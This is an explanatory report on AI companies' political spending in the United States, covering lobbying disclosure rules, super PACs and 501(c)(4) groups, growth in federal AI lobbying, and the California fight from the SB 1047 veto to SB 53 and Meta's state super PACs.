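# AI industry political spending and the campaign for AI safety laws

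## How companies spend money on American politics, and when it counts as counter-mobilization

Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), along with their investors and executives, have become large spenders in American politics. They pay lobbyists in Washington, finance election advertising and campaign against bills in state legislatures. Much of this spending is normal for a growing industry, but part of it responds to a campaign for AI safety laws, meaning binding rules against severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters of these laws have also raised a lot of money since late 2025, much of it from Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, Google and Meta.

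### The two sides

The best-known spenders on the industry side are Meta, OpenAI executives and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on political money, put the political giving of AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center counts Anthropic, which finances the safety side, as part of the industry, so the total includes money both for and against safety laws.

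Safety advocates are the groups, researchers and legislators who seek binding rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They typically want developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the government. Some also want outside audits or legal protection for employees who raise concerns.

Some leaders on both sides have warned that AI is dangerous. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a nonbinding statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The two sides disagree about what the law should require and whether Congress or the states should write it. Critics of OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz accuse them of buying weak rules, while critics of Anthropic accuse it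 of seeking rules that would burden its rivals. Each company has a commercial stake in the rules, and its defenders say it is arguing for good policy.

States have passed AI laws mainly because Congress has not. Tanglis and O'Grady wrote that, as of early 2026, Congress had not regulated AI "in any meaningful way". California and New York have enacted laws for frontier developers, and a law in either state applies to companies that operate nationwide. Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, therefore matters a great deal to both sides. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to get Congress to bar state AI rules, and that December President Trump issued an executive order with a similar aim.

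### Following a million dollars

An AI company with a million dollars to spend on federal politics can use four main channels, which differ in how much they allow the company to do and how much of the spending the public can see.

**Lobbying** is paid contact with officials to influence policy. A company with in-house lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and then file quarterly reports. Under the U.S. House Clerk's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), each report gives total spending to the nearest $10,000, the issues and bills involved, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names. A newly listed lobbyist must also disclose senior government posts held in the previous 20 years.

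If the company spends its million on lobbyists, the public learns the total and a good deal about its purpose. The filing has to describe the specific issue, not just give a bill number. But the company does not have to divide the million among the bills it lists, name the officials its lobbyists met, or say whether it supported or opposed a bill. It can also obscure the issue with vague wording. Tanglis and O'Grady, who searched the filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers", warn that a company lobbying on data centers may write only "energy infrastructure".

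The total can mislead because companies can choose how to calculate it. If the company spends $400,000 of its million on airtime for ads that urge voters to call their representatives, the lobbying law's own accounting method leaves out the airtime fees, and the company reports about $600,000. The Clerk of the U.S. House also lets companies use a method from the tax code, which counts this kind of grassroots campaign as well as lobbying of state officials. Two companies with identical operations can therefore report different amounts. Adding up the filings can also count the same money twice, because a company's total already includes what it paid outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income.

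**Capped contributions** go directly to candidates, and the company's million dollars is nearly useless here because a corporation may not give to federal candidates. It may set up a political action committee (PAC), but the PAC has to raise its money from individuals, chiefly the company's executives, staff and shareholders, as the accounting firm GRF CPAs & Advisors explains in *Brush Up on Campaign Contributions Rules* (2024). The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, lists the caps for 2025 and 2026 in *Contribution limits*. A person may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year, so raising a million in one year takes at least 200 donors. An established PAC may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. The primary, in which a party's voters choose their candidate, and the general election count separately, so the PAC may give each candidate $10,000 in total, and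 a million dollars would cover 100 candidates at that maximum. An executive may personally give a candidate up to $3,500 per election.

Nearly all of these contributions are public, because campaigns and PACs report their donors to the FEC. Lobbyists and their employers must also report their own political contributions to the Clerk of the U.S. House twice a year. Contribution caps are low enough that no single company can dominate a candidate's fundraising this way.

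A **super PAC** may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them or their campaigns. Its spending on advertising for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure.

Two court decisions in 2010 made this possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent expenditures by corporations. It had accepted limits on contributions in an earlier case, *Buckley v. Valeo*, because a candidate might trade favors for a gift. But it reasoned that independent spending, which the candidate does not control, does "not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", as quoted by the FEC. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* explains that super PACs arose two months later from a federal appeals court's ruling in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. According to the FEC, that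 court held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a group that does nothing else, so it struck down the limits on such donations.

Now the company can write one check for the full million. Both cases left disclosure rules in place. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld reporting rules for political advertisers, and super PACs must still name their donors, as the Center for Public Integrity notes in *SpeechNow.org et. al. v. FEC*. A voter who looks up the super PAC will find the company, the amount and the candidates its ads supported or attacked. The Campaign Legal Center rejects the Court's premise, arguing that a super PAC can decide who is able to run and that winners remember who helped them. It also doubts that much of the spending is independent.

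**501(c)(4) groups**, named after a paragraph of the tax code, are nonprofits that may engage in politics and generally need not name their donors. If the company gives its million to one of these groups, the public may see the group's ads and never learn who paid for them. The group can also pass the money to a super PAC, which then truthfully names the group as its donor, and the company's name appears nowhere. Critics call this "dark money". A donor can still choose to announce the gift.

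These are federal rules. States set their own rules for lobbying state government and for state elections, so a campaign over a California bill may barely appear in federal filings.

### What makes spending a counter-mobilization

The filings don't record why a company spent its money. A chipmaker that wants an export license and an investor who wants to defeat a safety bill can use the same lobbying firm and fill in the same form. Sociologists have long studied how movements provoke organized opposition, and their work helps to tell the two apart.

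Scholars began studying countermovements after the movements of the 1960s, when it became clear that opponents of women's rights, civil rights and environmental protection were organizing too. They have not agreed on a definition. In Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), the sociologist Simin Fadaee explains that some writers count any movement that resists social change, while others, including Fadaee, count only those that mobilize against another movement. The narrower definition is more useful for AI because it requires an identifiable opponent, whereas almost any company that fights regulation would meet the broader one.

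In an influential 1996 article, which Fadaee summarizes, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argue that such opposition arises when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help the opposition organize. A movement that makes little progress rarely provokes opposition, since its opponents can ignore it.

Opposition to climate policy is an industry-led case that shows these conditions. *Foundations of climate change denial* (Jacques and Dunlap, 2025) dates the organized opposition to 1992, after the Rio Earth Summit put global environmental problems on the international agenda, a sign that the environmental movement was succeeding. Fossil fuel companies' interests were threatened, and their allies were conservative activists who, according to Jacques and Dunlap, needed a new cause after the Soviet Union collapsed.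 The paper cites a count of 91 organizations in this network with a combined income of over $7 billion between 2003 and 2010, though that figure covers all of the organizations' activities, not just their climate work.

An AI company has customers and shareholders rather than loosely attached supporters, so it is not a social movement. Fadaee also separates movements from interest groups, which are more tightly organized. But companies often back countermovements. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) cites an older observation that countermovements typically represent economic interests that the new movement directly challenges. Counter-mobilization is a broader term for organized political action taken in response to another group's campaign, in order to block or reverse it. A corporation, a trade association or a protest group can all do this.

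Three marks separate it from ordinary business lobbying:

- **Timing.** The spending follows a gain by the other side.
- **Target.** It is aimed at the other side's bills or people.
- **Message.** It answers the other side's arguments.

Timing needs the most care, because scholars disagree about how much a movement must gain before opposition to it counts as counter-mobilization. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of groups opposed to climate action around the world, emphasizes enacted policy, because a law raises costs for particular people and gives them something definite to attack. Jacques and Dunlap think the threat of success is enough. The looser standard makes more sense for AI, because a company that waits for a governor's signature before objecting has waited too long. A bill that clears a committee or passes one chamber should therefore count as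 a gain.

The message mark comes from Meyer and Staggenborg's definition, which Brulle and Aronczyk quote. Under that definition, movements and countermovements make competing claims on the state and compete for media and public attention. An industry that simply asks for a tax credit is making a claim on the state without competing against anyone else's claim.

### Two easy cases

A chipmaker that pays lobbyists to ask the Commerce Department for looser limits on chip sales to China is doing ordinary business lobbying, however large the sum. The limits came mainly from national security officials, so the spending does not follow a victory by safety advocates, even if some advocates approve of the limits. Its target is a trade rule, and its message is about lost sales and foreign competitors, so it meets none of the criteria for counter-mobilization. It would look more like counter-mobilization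 if safety groups had drafted an export bill and pushed it through a committee, and the chipmaker had then hired a new team to stop it.

Suppose a state legislator writes a frontier AI bill that passes. She then runs for Congress, and a super PAC financed by AI investors buys ads in her primary warning that laws like hers will eliminate jobs and give China the lead in AI. The spending meets all three criteria for counter-mobilization because it follows her bill's success, targets her, and answers her argument for the law. This example closely resembles the campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act.

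Real campaigns are rarely this clear. A super PAC may decide that voters care little about AI and attack the legislator over taxes or immigration instead. The timing and target would still fit counter-mobilization, but the ad would not address anything she had said about AI, so the evidence on message would have to come from what the donors told reporters or other politicians. A company may also have mixed motives, opposing a bill both because it would cost money and because safety advocates wrote it.

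Safety advocates are also counter-mobilizing if they raise money because an industry super PAC has targeted one of their allies. The sociologists Mayer Zald and Bert Useem, whom Fadaee quotes, described the relationship between opposing movements as a "loosely coupled tango of mobilization and demobilization". The two sides need not be equally strong. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights, but the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer.

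The marks of counter-mobilization are easier to check for some spending channels than for others. Super PAC filings list dates, donors and the candidates attacked, which is most of the information needed to judge timing and target. A lobbying report identifies the bill but not the company's position on it. Anyone can watch a 501(c)(4) group's ad, but it may be impossible to establish whether an AI company paid for it.

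## The growth of federal lobbying on AI, 2022 to 2026

Federal lobbying on AI has grown quickly since 2022 by every available measure. These measures are crude, though, and include lobbying on computer chips, electricity, copyright and military contracts as well as on safety laws.

### Counting lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, and their number had grown by 168% since 2022.

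| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyists on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 68 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 74 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 153 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 406 |

The clients are the companies, trade associations and nonprofits that the lobbyists represent. Because many clients share lobbyists, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Pairings grew faster than the number of lobbyists, from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairings. Unions, universities and advocacy groups, including safety groups, made up the rest.

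Opposition to safety laws probably did not drive most of this growth. The number of lobbyists rose 66% in 2023, before any state legislature had taken up a major bill on frontier AI, but only 15% in 2025, when California and New York enacted their laws. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gave companies in almost every industry a reason to care about AI policy.

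Lobbying forms have no category for AI, so Tanglis and O'Grady searched the written descriptions in the filings. They counted a lobbyist if a filing mentioned artificial intelligence, data centers or autonomous vehicles, or a related term such as "large language model". One mention in one quarter was enough, even if the lobbyist worked only on tax issues for the rest of the year.

This method counts many people with no interest in safety laws. A hospital lobbyist who wants Medicare to pay for AI-assisted scans is counted the same as a lobbyist trying to defeat a bill on catastrophic risk. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists by this count, three more than Amazon. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, had the most, with 91.

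A search for AI alone, without data centers and self-driving cars, would still find about 3,200 lobbyists in 2025, or 23% of all federal lobbyists, because about 90% of those counted had filings that mentioned AI itself. The vagueness of the term is a bigger problem, since "AI" can refer to almost anything. Some companies may also have started writing "AI" where they used to write "software" or "automation", which would make the growth look larger than it was.

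The search also misses some lobbying. Vague wording hides work on data centers, and Tanglis and O'Grady note that data center companies also try to influence electricity rules through Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proceedings, which do not appear in lobbying reports.

Public Citizen, which published the count, takes a side in this dispute. In its press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, study co-author Eileen O'Grady urges Congress to reject "blanket preemption" and write enforceable rules for AI. Her position is no reason to doubt the count, since anyone can repeat the search. But the count cannot establish the study's further claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation.

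### Counting dollars

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, estimates how much lobbying firms earn from AI work. Its *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put the total for 2025 at almost $130 million, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. More than 100 of the clients had never hired lobbyists before.

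The two estimates are inconsistent, because a 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in early 2025, more than the supposed record at the end of that year. Bloomberg must have changed its method or revised its data, so the 36% figure is safer to use than a comparison of the two quarters. Any such estimate also depends on a judgment about how much of each fee to count, because a lobbying firm reports one fee per client and does not divide it by issue.

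Company totals are more reliable because they come directly from the filings, but they cover every subject a company lobbies on. Meta spent more on federal lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent record amounts in the first half of 2026, while spending by Google and Microsoft held steady, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

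| Company | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Google | $13.1 million | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $2.22 million |

Growth has come from the companies that specialize in AI. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It later spent more in six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's spending has hardly changed. It spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*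 that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

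POGO's total seems to include more than the companies' own filings. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the filings add up to only $4.4 million, based on figures in Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. POGO may have double-counted the fees of outside lobbying firms. The Albanian news site 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) put the third-quarter total at nearly $6 million, with a record for each company. On that narrower count, spending still rose by about a third from the second quarter to the third.

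Totals for Google vary similarly. Axios reported $3.57 million for the second quarter of 2026. Issue One, a group that wants stricter rules on political money, reported $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day*.

### What Anthropic lobbied on, line by line

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and its filing describes the work in more detail than some of its competitors provide. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) names seven lobbyists and lists 25 separate matters. They fall into roughly these groups:

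| Subject | Matters listed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, export controls and copying of models | Export controls and distillation; distillation on its own; the AI Diffusion Rule; the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts | 6 |
| Defense and intelligence | Procurement and acceptable use; the annual defense bill; the annual intelligence bill; the Responsible AI Defense Act; the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | 5 |
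| Possibly safety rules | AI legislation, regulations and standards; oversight; reliability, cybersecurity and national security; the AI National Security Safeguards Act; the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act | 5 |
| Jobs and the economy | The AI workforce; the Workforce Transparency, Economy of the Future Commission and AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Acts | 4 |
| Energy, health care and research funding | Energy infrastructure; AI in health care; money for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission | 3 |
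| Child safety | The GUARD and KIDS Acts | 2 |

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which a competitor can do to copy a product cheaply. Copyright and antitrust do not appear in the filing.

At most five of the 25 matters on the list concern safety rules. If Anthropic had divided its spending evenly, those five would account for about $400,000, but the split was almost certainly uneven, and the true figure could be far higher or lower.

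The timing of Anthropic's spending matches its disputes with the government more closely than any gain by safety advocates. In early 2026, the company was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026), lists military procurement and acceptable use among its subjects. The filing also names three new lobbyists, including a former White House liaison to the Senate and a former Defense Department aide. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline.

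The target of the lobbying is harder to judge because only two of the five matters that may concern safety name a bill, and the other three are so broad that they could cover almost any AI rule. The best evidence of the message is Anthropic's public position. The company is pressing Congress to adopt "guardrails" for the industry, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) in the New York Post. Its lobbying on safety rules therefore more likely supported than opposed them, and nothing in the filing is clear evidence of counter-mobilization against safety advocates.

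Meta's reports give a different picture of what an AI company wants from Washington. Quiver Quantitative (2026), a financial data site, reproduced the text of its $7.08 million filing for the first quarter of 2026, which names about 40 bills. Most concern children's safety online, social media, privacy or fraud. Only three bear clearly on the rules for AI developers that safety advocates care about:

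- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers.
- The SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations.
- The RISE Act would shield some developers from lawsuits.

Safety advocates have sought protections like those in the first bill, while the other two would mainly relieve companies of legal burdens. The filing does not give Meta's position on any of the three, but it shows that a large share of Meta's lobbying budget, the biggest in the industry, goes to disputes that would exist even if the company had never built an AI model.

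OpenAI's filings are too vague for even a rough estimate. The company's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers $890,000 of spending in the last quarter of 2025, names no bills and lists only the topics of artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy.

Gold reported that AI companies began lobbying on antitrust in the third quarter of 2026. This topic, too, could have little to do with safety if a company is worried about a merger, but it could be closely related to safety if competitors want permission to coordinate on safety measures.

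### Supporters and opponents of safety rules in the same totals

POGO's combined lobbying total includes spending by Anthropic, one of the main corporate supporters of AI safety rules, so it should not all be counted as opposition to such rules. Anthropic spent about 60% more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO acknowledges in its article that some of the companies favor more oversight.

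James Andrew Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis and a former diplomat, explained the critics' case against Anthropic to the Post: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Lewis may be right that Anthropic would gain. That bears on the company's motives and on whether the rules would be good ones, but money spent lobbying for a safety law still counts as support for the law, even if the company's reasons are selfish.

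OpenAI has taken different positions on different rules. In March 2025, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, discussed the company's priorities at the White House, according to a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence. They included preemption of state AI laws, "balanced" export controls, access to copyrighted material, infrastructure investment and government adoption of AI. Only preemption directly threatened state safety laws. In June 2026, according to another of the group's profiles, OpenAI supported an executive order on testing models before release. Under the order, companies may give the government up to 30 days to check a new model for cybersecurity risks.

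That testing is voluntary, whereas safety advocates want binding rules. A company can support a mild measure because it thinks the measure is sensible, because it hopes to prevent a stricter one, or both. Lobbying for national AI rules is similarly ambiguous. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that large AI companies generally prefer a single federal standard to separate state laws. A company that wanted Congress to match California's safety requirements nationwide and one that wanted Congress to override them could both report lobbying on "federal AI standards".

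## California, from the SB 1047 veto to Meta's state super PACs

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers legally responsible for trying to prevent catastrophes. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53. By then Meta had begun putting tens of millions of dollars into committees that help elect state legislators.

### What SB 1047 required

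Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of such models.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to write a safety plan before training began and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The developer would also have needed a way to turn off models it directly controlled, and the attorney general could have held the developer liable if those models caused harm or threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill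 opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists yearly audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

### Supporters, opponents and two disputed claims

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned on a podcast about the precedent the bill would set, Pluribus News reported. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies".

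Some opponents of SB 1047 came from outside the AI companies. Eight California Democrats in the U.S. House asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly criticized it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, also opposed it. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI and accused the company of violating its own safety procedures. The bill's official sponsors included the youth group Encode Justice and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

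The startup incubator Y Combinator made the most alarming claim. In a letter that more than 130 startup founders signed, it warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). An early version of the bill made it perjury to lie to the state about how a company had designed or tested a model. But the claim was wrong, because perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, and a developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed it.

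Critics had a stronger argument about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Few startups spend $100 million on training, so the bill's main duties would not have applied to most of them, but many build their products on open models from larger companies. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing these models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. The shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. But the duty of reasonable care still covered some modified copies, and a developer cannot recall a model once it is public, so a cautious legal department might well have advised against release.

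Ion Stoica, a cofounder of the software company Databricks, told Local News Matters that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. The bill failed, but the best open models are now Chinese.

In August 2024, Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury provision, replaced a proposed state division for frontier models with a smaller board, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. They also changed the developer's duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care". Anthropic had lobbied for several of these changes, including the removal of the division, and the amendments reduced the company's own obligations under the bill. Anthropic then gave the amended bill tentative support in a letter to Newsom, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI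 waged a $27 million proxy war*.

Opposition in the legislature grew over the summer. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). On August 28 the Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day 30 to 9 (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, encyclopedia entry). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, so the bill had not passed with enough votes to override a veto by Newsom.

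### What companies disclosed about their lobbying

California's lobbying filings, like federal reports, do not break down spending by bill, so nobody can calculate from them how much companies spent against SB 1047. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom, noted this limit in an analysis of the record lobbying in summer 2024.

Google's filing reported $10.7 million for July through September 2024, when SB 1047 passed and Newsom vetoed it, up from an average of about $261,000 in the two previous quarters. Most of the money, $9.75 million, went to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism, according to a separate CalMatters (2024) article. That left less than $1 million for everything else, and Google listed more than 30 bills, so the total is a poor measure of what it spent on SB 1047.

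Other companies spent less. Amazon reported more than $918,000 for the quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, again for all state lobbying. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

Wiener told CalMatters that Google's effort against his bill in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and happened mostly online. Much of what the opponents did, such as writing letters, recording podcasts and phoning members of Congress, costs little and may never appear in a lobbying report.

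On September 13, 2024, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, Google also gave $107,500 in campaign contributions to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, and Newsom was not among the recipients, so the contributions are poor evidence that Google bought the veto.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then made three main criticisms of the bill:

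- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on even basic functions of a large system.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a catastrophe, and said that a California law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He also announced that he would work with Li and other experts on a replacement.

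In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener complained that the veto left the developers of a dangerous technology with no binding federal or state restrictions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, disputed Newsom's veto message line by line. He argued that most of what Newsom called strict safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

### SB 53 keeps the disclosure and drops most of the liability

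Li's group published its report in June 2025 and recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener already had a bill in progress, SB 53, but it dealt only with whistleblowers and public computing. In July he added safety rules that drew on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
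|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required and published |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care to avoid critical harms | No general duty |
| Shutdown | Ability to turn off models under the developer's control | None |
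| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection mainly for employees who work on safety risks |
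| Cloud companies | Identity checks on customers who could train a covered model | None |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Public computing | Plan for a state cluster, CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute |

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer decides for itself how to manage catastrophic risk, but it has to publish its approach, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks its own rules. If a company spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, compared with the $100 million it would have been under SB 1047.

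SB 53 left out most of the provisions that companies had fought hardest in SB 1047 and kept those they had largely ignored. In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters about testing and liability but barely mentioned whistleblowers, according to Local News Matters. A draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final vote.

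Companies softened their positions as the bill became milder. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI did not support it, and asked Newsom in August to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had joined certain federal or European agreements. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the law's provisions for coordination with federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI laws might violate the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce.

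SB 53 probably became law because it was easy for companies to comply with and drew on a report from the governor's own experts. The largest developers had already made voluntary promises about testing and safety to the White House and at international summits, and much of the law made those promises binding. Congress had also passed neither a national safety law nor a ban on state ones, which fit Newsom's argument that California might have to act alone.

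### Did industry pressure decide the veto?

The best evidence that it did is SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored where a system operated. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues, and also mostly ignores where a system operates. If those objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The bills differ far more on liability, shutdown and audits, which matter to companies because they create legal risk and expense.

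But Newsom may have disliked those provisions even without lobbying. At an AI symposium in May 2024, three months before the final votes, he warned lawmakers that regulating too much could put California "in a perilous position." Technology companies employ many Californians and pay a lot of the state's taxes, and any governor would consider that before signing a bill the companies hated. Prominent members of his own party also objected to the bill, which made a veto easier to defend politically.

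Newsom's record on other bills does not suggest that he simply obeyed the industry. By his own account, he signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before the veto. He also followed through on his complaint about evidence by convening experts and later signing a bill that drew on their report.

Newsom made a similar choice in October 2025, when he vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted AI companion chatbots for children, and signed a milder chatbot bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had led a new coalition, the American Innovators Network, that advertised against AB 1064. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that the coalition spent over $50,000 in three months. Newsom seems to have consistently preferred rules that companies could accept.

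Industry opposition probably mattered a great deal, but mostly because of its arguments and the companies' importance to California's economy. The disclosed lobbying spending looks too small, and too focused on other bills, to explain the veto. The bill's real faults, especially the uncertainty over open models, also made the industry's arguments easier to accept. What Newsom and company executives said to each other in private could change this assessment, but lobbying reports would not show it.

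### Meta's committees

In August 2025, before Newsom had signed SB 53, Meta announced a committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. According to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, a spokesperson said that Sacramento's rules could "stifle innovation, block AI progress" and endanger the state's lead in technology. In September, Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states.

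These committees are the state equivalent of federal super PACs. In California, an individual can give a legislative candidate only $5,900 per election, but independent expenditures have no limit. Meta put $65 million into the two committees, according to AllSides' news summary *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) gives $65 million as the amount Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend during the 2026 elections, in states including California, Illinois and Texas.

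Google joined Meta in a third committee, California Leads, which started with $10 million, half from each company, according to *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races* (Greene, 2026).

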